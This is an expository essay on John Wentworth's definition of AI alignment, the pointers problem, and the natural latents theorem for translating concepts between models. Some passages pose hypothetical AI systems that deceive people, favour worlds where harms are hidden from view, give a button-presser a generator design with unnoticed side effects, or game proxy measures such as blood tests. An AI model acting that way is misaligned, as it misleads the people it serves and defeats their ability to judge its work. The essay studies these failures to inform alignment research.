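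Wentworth thinks such patterns are more robust than they seem. They can be approximate, and they still hold under a more detailed theory. A gas, for example, still has a temperature after physicists learn to describe it molecule by molecule. A commenter doubted that old patterns always carry over to new theories and cited a negative result about worlds whose physical laws need only be computable. Another commenter replied that in a world without symmetries or other regularities, a brain would have to be about as large as its surroundings to predict them, so life could hardly have evolved there.

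If the pattern fails, the farmer can try to make the hens form a line, if that is part of what he wants, or go back to his reason for wanting the new hen third. The second option is the same as looking for the charger in the two-room example.

Nobody understands AI systems or human thinking as well as farmers understood hens, and Wentworth admits that he has to guess at the patterns. He trusts intuition to some extent because people had a basically correct idea of pecking orders centuries before anyone measured one. A reader replied that those people had plenty of hens to watch. The objection is fair, because people could correct their intuitions about hens by watching more of them but have had much less evidence to correct their intuitions about very capable AI.

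### Driftwood and thermostats

On Wentworth's account, the simplest thing that can be aligned is something that looks optimized. He imagines finding a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together tightly into a sphere, which random driftwood would not do. He conjectures that the shortest program describing the pile would contain an explicit step such as "minimize" or "solve", with the sphere as its target. We can then ask whether we want the wood to form a sphere.

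Wentworth relies on short descriptions because anyone can describe anything as optimized for something. A stone is perfectly optimized for lying where it lies, but saying so is no shorter than stating where it is. Wentworth lists several unresolved problems with the idea. The length of a description depends on what information is already available. For example, a book of random numbers has a short description for someone who owns another copy. Several goals usually fit the same evidence, and real optimization is imperfect. It is also unclear what kind of mathematical object a goal is.

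An agent produces optimized-looking results in many different conditions. A thermostat runs the heater longer on a cold night than on a mild one, and the room ends up equally warm on both. A bacterium swims differently depending on where it starts and still ends up near the sugar. Wentworth calls a system a basic agent if the shortest description of it is that it chooses its outputs, given its inputs, to make its environment look optimized for one consistent goal. On this definition, an agent is aligned to the extent that the results it tends to produce are aligned. The thermostat is aligned to the extent that the people in the room find the temperature comfortable. A general intelligence is a basic agent that can also solve a very wide range of subproblems, including kinds it has never encountered.

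Wentworth's definition differs from Hubinger's impact alignment because it considers results under many conditions. A hostile AI is impact aligned for as long as it has no opportunity to act, but Wentworth's definition also counts what it would do with the opportunity. Varying the conditions also helps to tell goals apart. "Keep the river clean" and "keep the river looking clean" describe the coatings factory equally well as long as every pollutant discolours the water. A colourless pollutant distinguishes the two goals, provided that whoever describes the results can detect it.

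Like Christiano, Wentworth warns against defining a system's goal by the process that made it. Such a definition would rule out, by wording alone, the possibility that an AI pursues something other than its training goal.

### Why a language model alone has no alignment

A model of the world doesn't have goals, so on this account it can't be aligned or misaligned. Wentworth describes language models as mainly models of parts of the world. Systems such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, are somewhat general planners built on top of such models. A planner also can't be aligned or misaligned until someone gives it a goal.

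The planner starts to have effects when somebody connects it to sensors and actuators, or to a person who acts on its answers. We can then check whether the goal it received matches human values, and whether its effects match the goal. ChaosGPT, which was given the goal of destroying humanity, clearly fails the first check and hopefully fails the second too. Whether a language model is aligned can therefore depend on the arrangement in which it is used.

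The goal in this sense includes more than the instruction states. A person who asks a system to light a candle does not usually add that it should avoid burning down the house. Whether the system's goal includes this depends on how the instruction becomes a goal, and Wentworth says that much of the question of alignment depends on this step.

A commenter objected that training leaves a language model with inclinations that may persist across many uses, especially where the instructions have gaps, so it makes sense to ask how aligned the model itself is. If this is right, it limits Wentworth's claim without contradicting his definition. A model that flatters people will probably do so both as a chatbot and as an email assistant, and how the model is used is just one more condition that can vary. Wentworth makes a similar exception for a sufficiently advanced planner, which might work out how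 people had connected it to the world and steer towards the same result through any connection. We could then call it aligned or misaligned without knowing how it was connected. In January 2025, he didn't think this was very relevant to existing systems yet.

### Values as the source of rewards

To say what an AI should be aligned to, Wentworth needs an account of what a person's values are. He rejects easily measured candidates, such as what people say they want, what they choose, or their dopamine levels. His account has to explain how rewarding experiences can shape what people value even though most people avoid heroin, which would be very rewarding. It also has to allow for people who value sports cars, which their distant ancestors never saw. He knows of only one class of model that meets these requirements, which Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt called value reinforcement learning.

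In this model, a person's brain infers what she values from her stream of good and bad feelings, much as a teacher infers a pupil's understanding of arithmetic from his marks. It looks for a short explanation of the stream, in which values attached to things in the world produce the feelings, with some noise. If she keeps feeling good around sports cars and nothing she already values accounts for it, the simplest explanation is that she values sports cars. The explanation can also include other causes, so she can attribute the pleasure of heroin to the drug's interference with the reward signal and not count it as evidence that heroin is worth having.

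People can therefore be wrong about their own values. Wentworth expects "I thought I valued this, but I didn't really" to be the typical case and "I used to value this, but now I don't" to be unusual. A commenter preferred a simpler account, in which a person's values at any moment are the results her behaviour tends towards, and those values change as she learns. The two accounts lead to different predictions, but Wentworth concedes that most people don't track the difference, so asking them probably wouldn't settle which account is right.

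Wentworth regards the model as an empirical claim. If nothing like it is true of people, then "a human's values", as he uses the phrase, refers to nothing. This part of the definition is less secure than the part about agents, because thermostats and bacteria certainly exist, however they are best described, while the mechanism behind human values might turn out to be completely different from his model.

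### The word "aligned" on both sides

A commenter, not Wentworth, wrote the one-sentence version of the definition that people often quote: a system is aligned if it "tends to generate optimized-looking stuff which is aligned to human values". The commenter approved of aiming for a result in the world instead of for an AI with a particular goal, because people ultimately care about the result.

But the summary uses "aligned" to define "aligned". The commenter noticed this and asked how to translate between the representation of the optimized results and that of human values. Wentworth agreed, replying that "the biggest piece unaddressed in this post" was what it means for two goals to be "aligned" when they may belong to somewhat different ontologies.

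Wentworth's account of human values covers where the judge's function *V* comes from, and his account of agents covers which results to judge, but he doesn't supply the translation *f*, which is a serious gap.

Looking at results from outside still requires translating between concepts. Wentworth notes that when a short program describes an agent, the goal in the description is usually a function of the program's latent variables. These variables belong to whoever is describing the agent, and may differ from both the AI's concepts and those of the person whose values count. For example, whether the coatings factory looks optimized for clean water depends on whether the describer knows about the solvent.

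### The pointers problem

Wentworth had already described the missing piece in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. Some variables in her model are observations *O*, some are her own actions *A*, and most of the rest are latent variables *Z*, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Her utility *u* depends mostly on *Z*. She can't observe *Z*, so she chooses the action *a* that maximises

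E[*u*(*Z*) | *O* = *o*, do(*A* = *a*)].

Here E is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by her probabilities, and "do" means she sets *A* herself instead of learning its value.

An AI trying to help her has its own model, with variables *Y*. (The forecast *z* in the river example is one setting of *Y*.) To apply her utility to its forecasts, it needs a function *f* from *Y* to *Z*, so that it can calculate *u*(*f*(*Y*)). The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the AI's model or in the world, correspond to *Z*, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth chose the name because the person's latent variables feel to her like pointers to real things rather than like variables.

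Two facts about her values make this hard. Her values aren't about complete physical states, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Yet she cares about how things really are, not just how they seem to her. Abram Demski, the alignment researcher from whom Wentworth took the name, thought the best statement of the difficulty was that what we care about can be seen as latent variables in our own model, but we value the actual states of things, not our estimates of them. If she valued only her estimates, the AI could do its job by deceiving her.

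A person may never find out whether she got what she wanted, and nothing in the mathematics requires an agent ever to learn its utility. In a later review of his 2020 post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque at the last minute, we may never know, but we would still have wanted it to be there.

She can value things she never thinks about, such as the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai. Her brain can't hold a complete model of the world, so Wentworth supposes that she stores rules for generating the details and works out only those she needs, as a programmer can define an infinite list and compute only a few entries. If her utility is a sum, Σ *u*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ), and a decision affects only *Z*₃, she only needs to compare *u*₃(*Z*₃) under each option. The other terms are still part of her utility, but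 she never calculates most of them.

### Worlds with hidden graves

Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In a few others, she sees mass graves, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, and ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that she dislikes seeing mass graves in the news. It would then prefer worlds where the killers hide the genocide. Wentworth explains this as a confusion between her utility and her estimate of it.

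Asking her to rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions would help only if she had enough time to think through their consequences and her own model were accurate enough to predict them. The actions would also have to fit her concepts, and Wentworth points out that genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's concepts.

The AI also can't rely on watching what she does. Her choices depend on her estimates of *Z*, and the AI can't learn from them how much she values the happiness of people they don't affect. One reader suggested inferring this from her donations. For example, giving $100 for clean water in Africa would show that she cares about this more than about AIDS in Pakistan. Another replied that people seldom match their donations to their values so carefully, and that a single act fits many descriptions. Someone who buys almonds may want almonds, protein, or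 a snack that is easy to eat while driving.

The worst case is a person whose model of the world is wrong. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI could misjudge values if its own model was badly specified. Wentworth thinks an error in the person's model is more serious, because designers can't choose that model. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing the person's utility function applies to, much as the diamond maximizer found no 6s to count in a quantum universe.

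Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. It puzzled some readers, since if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a harder version, in which people explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives in terms of the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts has to decide how much of this to keep, like the people who gave up caloric or their faith. Demski adds that she may not trust her own first reaction. An AI that could predict that reaction exactly still wouldn't know whether she would stand by it after careful thought.

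A reader of Demski's post answered that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so most of them would still guide her. This is plausible for ghosts, but it would be much less comforting if "person" or "happiness" turned out to have no counterpart in a better model.

Many concepts do have one. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tree tells you something about the next, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would notice them. (A theorem of 2025 gives conditions under which a concept must translate.)

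### A map for every hypothesis

A reviewer of the 2020 post considered the problem important but not very new, since de Blanc had studied nearly the same one. De Blanc's version has a single agent replacing its own model, while Wentworth's has an AI translating from a person's model. The reviewer thought that both the puzzle and a possible answer looked different once we remember that the person is still learning. The person has a range of hypotheses about the world rather than a final model, and their values must somehow apply to all of them.

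The reviewer proposed a formal version. The person has a rough ontology with a set of states *S*₀, a reward *r* for each state, and only partly specified rules for how states change. Each detailed hypothesis has its own set of states *S* and a map ι from *S* to *S*₀ that must respect those rules. The reward of a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)). This has the same form as de Blanc's *U* ∘ φ, but the agent doesn't have to search for a translation after a crisis, because it only considers hypotheses that already have one.

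This would have helped AIXI-atomic, because its designer could have left unspecified what carbon was made of. But *S*₀ never changes, so the method can't help a person whose rough ontology is itself mistaken. The reviewer also left open what happens when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in their rewards, as could happen with the two identical rooms.

### Would the AI just understand English?

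One reader asked why the pointers problem wouldn't solve itself, since a very capable AI would presumably understand what people mean by their words, and even what they would mean if their concepts were more coherent. Wentworth answered that understanding isn't enough. Suppose people train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what she means and still give her a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button.

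The reader objected that this example is about motivation, since an alien could come to agree with us on what "happiness" refers to and still not care whether humans are happy. Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, people need to know which ones they are, or have some other way of pointing to them, before they can build a training signal that refers to them.

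Motivation is a separate problem, but even a judge who wants only an accurate report from the AI needs some evidence, beyond good English, that the report matches what the AI's model predicts.

### Translation or trust

Demski doubts that translation is the right goal. His 2021 post separates the mismatch between ontologies, which he takes to be Wentworth's main subject, from several related problems. For instance, people can't evaluate whole worlds, and their behaviour fits many different sets of values. An AI that is still unsure what people value might also change their values to ones that are easier to satisfy.

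Wentworth's example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all these linked problems but have no variable for depression, while the people it is helping can only think of depression as one thing. The AI ought to be better at helping than they are. It would help less than it could if it fell back on their cruder model, and it shouldn't just convince them that the depression has gone.

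Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may not be a good one, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best bad translation. He also sees no strong reason for the people in the example to want a translation. He thinks they want an AI whose estimate of how depressed someone is follows the truth, as far as they can judge. That estimate needn't agree with their own, and they may come to trust it more. Similarly, someone who can't follow a psychiatrist's theory of depression might still trust the psychiatrist's judgment if the theory had led to better treatments and won the psychiatrist a Nobel Prize.

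Demski therefore proposes that an AI should maximise people's values using whatever models they believe keep track of what they care about. Nobody then has to write down *f*, but the proposal depends on people being good at deciding which models to trust. We trust the psychiatrist partly because other experts have checked her work and her patients have recovered. For the chemical that slowly changes how people in the valley live together, we have no outcome like a patient's recovery to check, and the most persuasive AI might not be the most accurate.

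### Judging a system from outside

A commenter called aysja agreed that there is something real about systems that robustly make the world look optimized, but thought Wentworth was wrong to define them by how their behaviour looks. The commenter called this definition "behaviorist" because it describes how inputs become outputs but not what inside the system is responsible. Wentworth lists the missing part, the concrete signs that make something look optimized, as one of several open problems, while aysja sees it as more like the whole problem.

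Aysja also distrusts theories that begin with an ideal reasoner who considers every possible world. No real mind can do this, and aysja suspects that intelligence consists in finding and using abstractions, which minds do because their resources are limited. Another commenter once held a similar view but now thinks that training a neural network may approximate the ideal, because many ordinary search methods favour simple hypotheses almost by accident. A third doubted that the trained network also approximates the ideal when given a new problem.

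Wentworth's essay bases its definition on a system's results because talking about the system's world model or plans would assume something about its internal structure. Many researchers conjecture that anything that behaves like an agent must have such structure, but nobody has proved it, and he didn't want the definition to depend on it. This is a reasonable choice for a definition, since a thermostat and a language model have little in common internally.

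Aysja's objection is stronger if we want to use the definition as a test. From outside, we can observe a system only in conditions that have already come up, but the definition also covers conditions that haven't. We could run the factory for ten years without giving it a cheap way to pollute invisibly. To find out what it would do if it had one, we would probably have to look inside, and we would need to know which of its internal variables represent the river.

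### Desires and values

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brain-like AI would be motivated, argued that Wentworth's account of values describes desires instead. He said that if you asked a stranger for ten everyday cases where her desires and values differ, the account would match her desires every time. Wentworth disagreed, replying that desires are mostly about immediate or expected reward, while values are about whatever produces the rewards, which is why they seem deeper and longer-term.

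Byrnes suggested that people call something they desire a value when they are also drawn to the idea of themselves doing it. He desires to scratch an itchy nose, for example, but doesn't particularly value it. A man who stays in bed when he should be leaving for work likes the feel of the pillow but doesn't like to think of himself as someone still lying there. Byrnes expects that the man would say staying in bed doesn't fit his values, but would stay there anyway. Byrnes didn't think the difference between desires and values was one of time, since a desire can be long-term, such as wanting to be a father someday.

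Wentworth counted the itch as a very small value, because an AI that governed the world according to our values should, other things being equal, make sure the nose gets scratched. He agreed that self-reflection is a large part of valuing and thought his model could explain why. If someone really values an activity, both the activity and the thought of themselves doing it should feel good. If only one does, their brain has evidence that something is distorting the reward signal, as with heroin.

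Byrnes replied that he wouldn't mind if the AI stopped his nose from itching in the first place, but if he really wanted children, he would not accept an AI that removed that wish. He also pointed out that the same action can appeal to us or put us off depending on how we think about it, even when we are just deciding what to eat, and that it is unclear what an AI aligned with our values should do then. Wentworth said that they agreed more than he had thought.

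The disagreement matters because people who accept the same description of an outcome can still judge it differently, depending on which side they take. An AI that manages the man's household could wake him or let him sleep. Even if it knows all the facts, including how he feels about the pillow and about himself, and he agrees with all of them, whether it has done well depends on which feeling counts as evidence of what he values.

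In another thread, Byrnes asked what in Wentworth's model makes people act, since there ought to be some quantity that is high exactly when a person does something. Wentworth had taken this quantity to be the person's values, or her estimate of them. He changed his mind because people sometimes do things they know at the time to be against their values, so neither can control action directly.

Byrnes places the value function in the brain's striatum and the model of the world in the cortex. Wentworth thinks the mind contains only an estimate of a person's true value function. As with any latent variable, there may be nothing real for the estimate to match. In that case, the man in bed could be in the same position regarding his own values as the woman who wanted the ghosts to be happy.

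## A theorem on when concepts translate between models

The woman who wanted the ghosts to be happy had a concept with no counterpart in a better model of the world. Wentworth expects most human concepts to have one. As he explains in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an abstraction usually summarises the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it, and the summary is much smaller than the part it describes. A driver ten miles away needs to know that a bridge is closed, but not where each of its bolts is. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

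*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) concedes that a neural network's concepts might have no faithful mapping to a person's, although early attempts to look inside networks suggest otherwise. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks a narrower question that mathematics can answer. If two agents predict the same data but explain it with different latent variables, when can one agent be sure that her latent variable is a function of the other's?

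### Mediation and redundancy

The two agents are Alice, who represents the person, and Bob, who represents the AI. Both predict two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be readings from two instruments. They agree on what the observables are, on how to divide the data into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and on the probability of every pair of readings. Alice explains the readings with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob explains them with a latent Λᴮ, which may look nothing like hers.

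Each latent must fully explain why the two readings go together. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) *P*(*x*₂ | λ), for every value λ of the latent.

In words, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂ once we know the latent. For example, the early rolls of a loaded die help us predict later rolls only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones, so the loading is a mediator.

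The other condition, redundancy, is that anyone can work out the latent from either observable alone. There must be functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that, with probability 1,

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The colour of a bicycle is roughly like this, since any small patch of a photograph of the frame shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund", and a latent that meets both conditions a "natural latent".

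### The proof for two observables

If Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator, then hers is a function of his. The exact case has a short proof when the latents take discrete values, such as "hot" and "cold".

Fix any value *b* of Bob's latent that has some chance of occurring, and any value *v* of Alice's. Let *p* be the probability, given *b*, that *f*₁(*X*₁) equals *v*. Because *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always agree, the probability that both equal *v* is also *p*. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *b*, so that probability is also *p* × *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. So given *b*, only one value of Alice's latent is possible. Calling that value *g*(*b*) gives Λᴬ = *g*(Λᴮ), which is the translation we wanted.

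The proof requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observables. In Alice's model, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always match. This depends only on the probabilities of the observables, so it also holds in Bob's model.

Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The redundancy error is the entropy *H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ), the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after someone sees *X*ᵢ. It is zero if the reading settles the matter, and one bit if the latent is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The mediation error, ε, is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still carry about each other when we know the latent. In the approximate theorem,

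*H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε + *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₁) + *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₂),

where ε is the mediation error of Bob's latent. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* reaches the result with a few standard inequalities. Whatever Bob's latent leaves uncertain about Alice's, *X*₁ would resolve all but *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₁) of it. The part that *X*₁ would resolve is something *X*₁ knows and Bob's latent doesn't. If *X*₂ knows it too, it counts towards ε, and if not, it counts towards *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₂).

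### Why the guarantee needs redundancy

Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his for every mediator he could have chosen. He could have chosen *X*₁ itself, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. Her latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁. He could also have chosen *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition, so no weaker condition would give her the guarantee.

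A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that this argument doesn't show that Alice's latent mediates. A latent that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob could use, but it explains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell rule out such cases by assuming that Alice's latent is a mediator. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

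If a person only wants a report from an AI, the requirements are therefore weaker than the term "natural latent" suggests. Her concept has to be redundant and the AI's latents have to mediate, but her concept doesn't need to explain everything the two observables have in common.

The redundancy condition is necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including one who stores raw readings and has no concepts. An actual AI is one particular Bob, and its latents might determine a human concept that fails the condition, perhaps because the AI learned from human writing, but the theorem can't guarantee this.

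### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*₁ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a small region on the left, and *X*₂ the same for a region on the right. Temperature is very nearly redundant because we can calculate it from either region. In an ideal gas, a region with a billion billion molecules determines it to about one part in a billion. Temperature also comes close to mediating, because collisions scramble the molecules so thoroughly that once we know the temperature, the details on the left don't help us predict the details on the right.

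Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature and instead tracks every molecule in the container as it was an hour ago. This information explains both regions completely, so it is a mediator, and by the theorem it must very nearly determine the temperature. It does, because the energy of the molecules hasn't changed. Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use the conditions in the same way to check whether a concept is likely to survive into theories nobody has thought of yet. The designer of 1900 would have wanted to run such a check on "carbon".

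### A coin flipped in two batches

A numerical example in the paper distinguishes the two conditions. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before she starts. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The median is very nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same one. Carol can work out the first batch's median exactly if she sees that batch, and if she sees only the second, she has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the two medians can easily differ. Such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves her with roughly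 one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem therefore implies that the bias nearly determines the median. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice and get a limit of about 0.12 bits. One of the two errors is zero, which tightens the limit to 0.058 bits.

Neither variable is a very good natural latent. The median is a poor mediator, because two batches from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have far more in common than a majority of heads. The bias falls short on redundancy. The paper describes the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long series of rolls, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation is. If Alice has seen one run of rolls, a second run of the same length gives her about half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. The post finds the same half-bit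 for pairs of almost perfectly correlated measurements that follow a bell curve, if the latent has to explain all of their agreement.

The half-bit doesn't matter much for a quantity like the bias. It means that Alice's estimate would be about 1.4 times as precise if she also had Bob's rolls, and after ten thousand rolls few people would care. Half a bit would matter a great deal for a yes-or-no question.

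### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Suppose that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that they match 90% of the time. They could be two cheap sensors for the same pollutant. If Alice takes *X*₁ as her latent, it mediates exactly, and she can of course read it from *X*₁. But someone who has only *X*₂ is wrong about it one time in ten, which makes a redundancy error of 0.469 bits:

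−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469.

Other choices of latent remove one error but leave another. A constant latent is perfectly redundant but explains none of the 0.531 bits of information that the sensors share. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes a hidden fair coin that each sensor copies with a 5.3% chance of error. The coin fully explains the sensors' agreement, but neither sensor shows for certain how it landed.

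| Alice's latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by *X*₁ | Uncertainty left by *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of *X*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| The hidden coin | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

If Alice uses *X*₁, Bob's latent can leave at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty about hers. This bound can't be lowered, because Bob reaches it if he uses *X*₂. The theorem therefore allows a translation between Alice and Bob that is wrong a tenth of the time, which might be acceptable for a weather forecast but not for judging whether a village's water is safe.

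The same post shows how fragile exact natural latents are. If Alice and Bob each hold one of two bits that always match, both can read the shared value with certainty. If we replace one of the bits with a random bit 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but Alice and Bob can no longer each compute something informative from their own bit and be certain that their results agree. In practice, any useful guarantee is therefore approximate, and its value depends on how large the errors are.

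### A proof that failed and its replacement

As with the hidden coin, observations narrow down many concepts without settling them. Wentworth and Lorell have a looser notion for such cases, the stochastic natural latent. It still has to mediate, but neither observable has to reveal it. It's enough that after seeing one observable, we would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. You may learn the same thing about the temperature from the mirror as from your skin, roughly whether it is above some threshold, but you can't learn the exact figure from either.

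In that August 2025 post, Wentworth and Lorell claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one (the stricter kind defined above) exists too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be something like "warm enough to fog the mirror". Because of this claim, they wrote the September paper entirely in terms of deterministic latents. But the proof has a fatal flaw, which Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found after about 20 hours of working through it, as they report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They still believed the claim, because in all their numerical searches the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

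The flaw didn't affect the paper's own theorems, which don't rely on that proof, but it left open how many concepts they cover. In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He called the argument unfit to print in prose. A commenter who had independently written the same conjecture in Lean before Lorell's post confirmed that the new proof also settles that version.

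The multiple in Lorell's proof is 1,771. Contributors soon reported lowering it to 698 and then to 96, and another reported that it can't be below 1.948. At 96, the proof guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below a tenth of a bit only if the stochastic latent's total error is about a thousandth of a bit or less. The true multiple is probably close to 2, which would make the result far more useful. Another contributor reported extending the result to any number of observables, with a limit that depends on that number.

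### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The theorem supplies the translation that an outcome definition needs, but only where its assumptions hold, so it matters how often they do.

For the river below the coatings factory, let *X*₁ be the results of chemical tests on water from the upper reach, and *X*₂ the results from the lower reach. "There is solvent in the river" is close to redundant, since either set would show it. If the AI's latents explain why the two sets of results agree, they must nearly determine whether there is solvent, even if nobody ever runs the tests. This is an improvement over watching the video. In the general pattern, as a commenter on the forum version described it, people and an AI start with the same expectations about some future observations. The AI then learns more, and people can in principle read the variable they care about from its latents without making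 the observations themselves.

This works only because somebody thought of chemical tests. If the observables are two video cameras, neither camera reveals the solvent, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The same commenter remarked that people often care about things they can't determine from ordinary sensors. Moreover, if Alice's concept is redundant, she could apply it directly to the AI's prediction of *X*₁, provided the AI will print out that prediction and she can interpret it. So the theorem covers the concepts for which people least need an AI's internal states. It helps most when the deciding observation, such as an autopsy, is one that people could interpret but would find expensive or harmful to make.

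How the data are divided matters too. If we have a year of readings from both reaches and divide them by place, the two halves share whatever was in the water each week. If we divide them by time, January to June and July to December, they share only what lasts all year, such as the rock the river runs over. So if Alice and Bob divide the data differently, each could have a perfect natural latent, but the two latents could represent different things.

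The hardest assumption to meet is that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities, because people want a capable AI to predict better than they do. Alice and Bob may disagree about other observables, so we could restrict the theorem to subjects where people already predict as well as the AI. Ideally it would also hold where people predict nearly as well, but in general it does not. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) had already given a counterexample. Alice is nearly certain that a cable transmits a million random bits faithfully. Bob is nearly certain that the cable is broken and that its output is independent of its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. The natural latent between input and output is the whole message for Alice and empty for Bob, and each latent fits the beliefs of the person who holds it to within about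 a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Readers of that post doubted that this is a defect. A short report of one decisive experiment can, and probably should, make neuroscientists divide up the brain differently. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the cable works, so it would be odd if they shared the concept of "the message that got through". *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls the counterexample the main remaining loophole and adds that the two agents could in principle settle such a difference by experiment. That is a fair answer for a cable but a poor one if Alice and Bob disagree about whether a new process will poison a valley, because the experiment would be to run the process.

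A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski (2025) introduced to a wider audience in *Condensation*, begins from a similar assumption. Eisenstat studies how to store information so that the parts relevant to a given question are easy to find. As *Condensation and Relevance* explains, he too tries to show that agents who agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will share many abstract concepts.

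### Health and consent

The theorem does not show that health, consent or any other value concept is a natural latent. Each has to be checked against particular data, and some are more likely to qualify than others.

Consent looks unpromising because it isn't redundant across single signs, such as a signature or a tone of voice. Wentworth and Lorell note that grouping many observations into two large blocks usually gives much smaller errors. Consent might therefore be redundant across larger pieces of evidence, such as everything a woman told her sister and everything she wrote in her diary, though a frightened person may leave the truth out of both.

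Depression may fail the other condition. If the psychologists Demski describes are right, bad sleep and low mood affect each other directly, and no single hidden variable explains why they go together.

A pupil's understanding of arithmetic is in between. It may well explain why her marks on different tests are correlated, but no single test reveals it. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies the common factor model, a standard statistical model for such explanations. It finds that even when we know the number of factors and have removed the usual ambiguity about how to orient them, the factors remain partly indeterminate. So two teachers could accept the same model and see the same marks, but still disagree about how well a pupil understands arithmetic.

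Even if we clearly succeeded in finding a natural latent, it would cover less than the ordinary word does. The forum post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* began from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Each might be a natural latent over the parts of its own object, but that doesn't make them one concept. Similarly, we might find one latent for the health of a newborn and another for the health of a 90-year-old man, and still need a reason to call both health.

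### Worlds that an optimizer has changed

The guarantee is weakest when an AI is considering plans that would change the world a great deal, which is also when people most need the translation. The agreed probabilities describe the world in which Alice and Bob formed their concepts, but a planner applies its model to the states its candidate plans would bring about, many of which nobody has ever seen.

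Suppose we can normally judge the health of someone's heart equally well from her blood tests or from how far she can walk. An AI asked to improve heart health finds a pill that makes the blood tests perfect but leaves the heart failing. The functions *f*₁ and *f*₂, which used to agree, now give different values. The translation *g* could match either one, because the equation Λᴬ = *g*(Λᴮ) holds with probability 1 under the old probabilities and so doesn't restrict *g* on states that had no chance of occurring.

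Approximation makes this worse because the errors are averaged over cases. If *g* is useless in a state that occurs once in a billion cases, the average uncertainty may rise by only a billionth of a bit. But an optimizer can make that state occur every time, and it may well do so if a mistranslation there makes a harmful plan look good.

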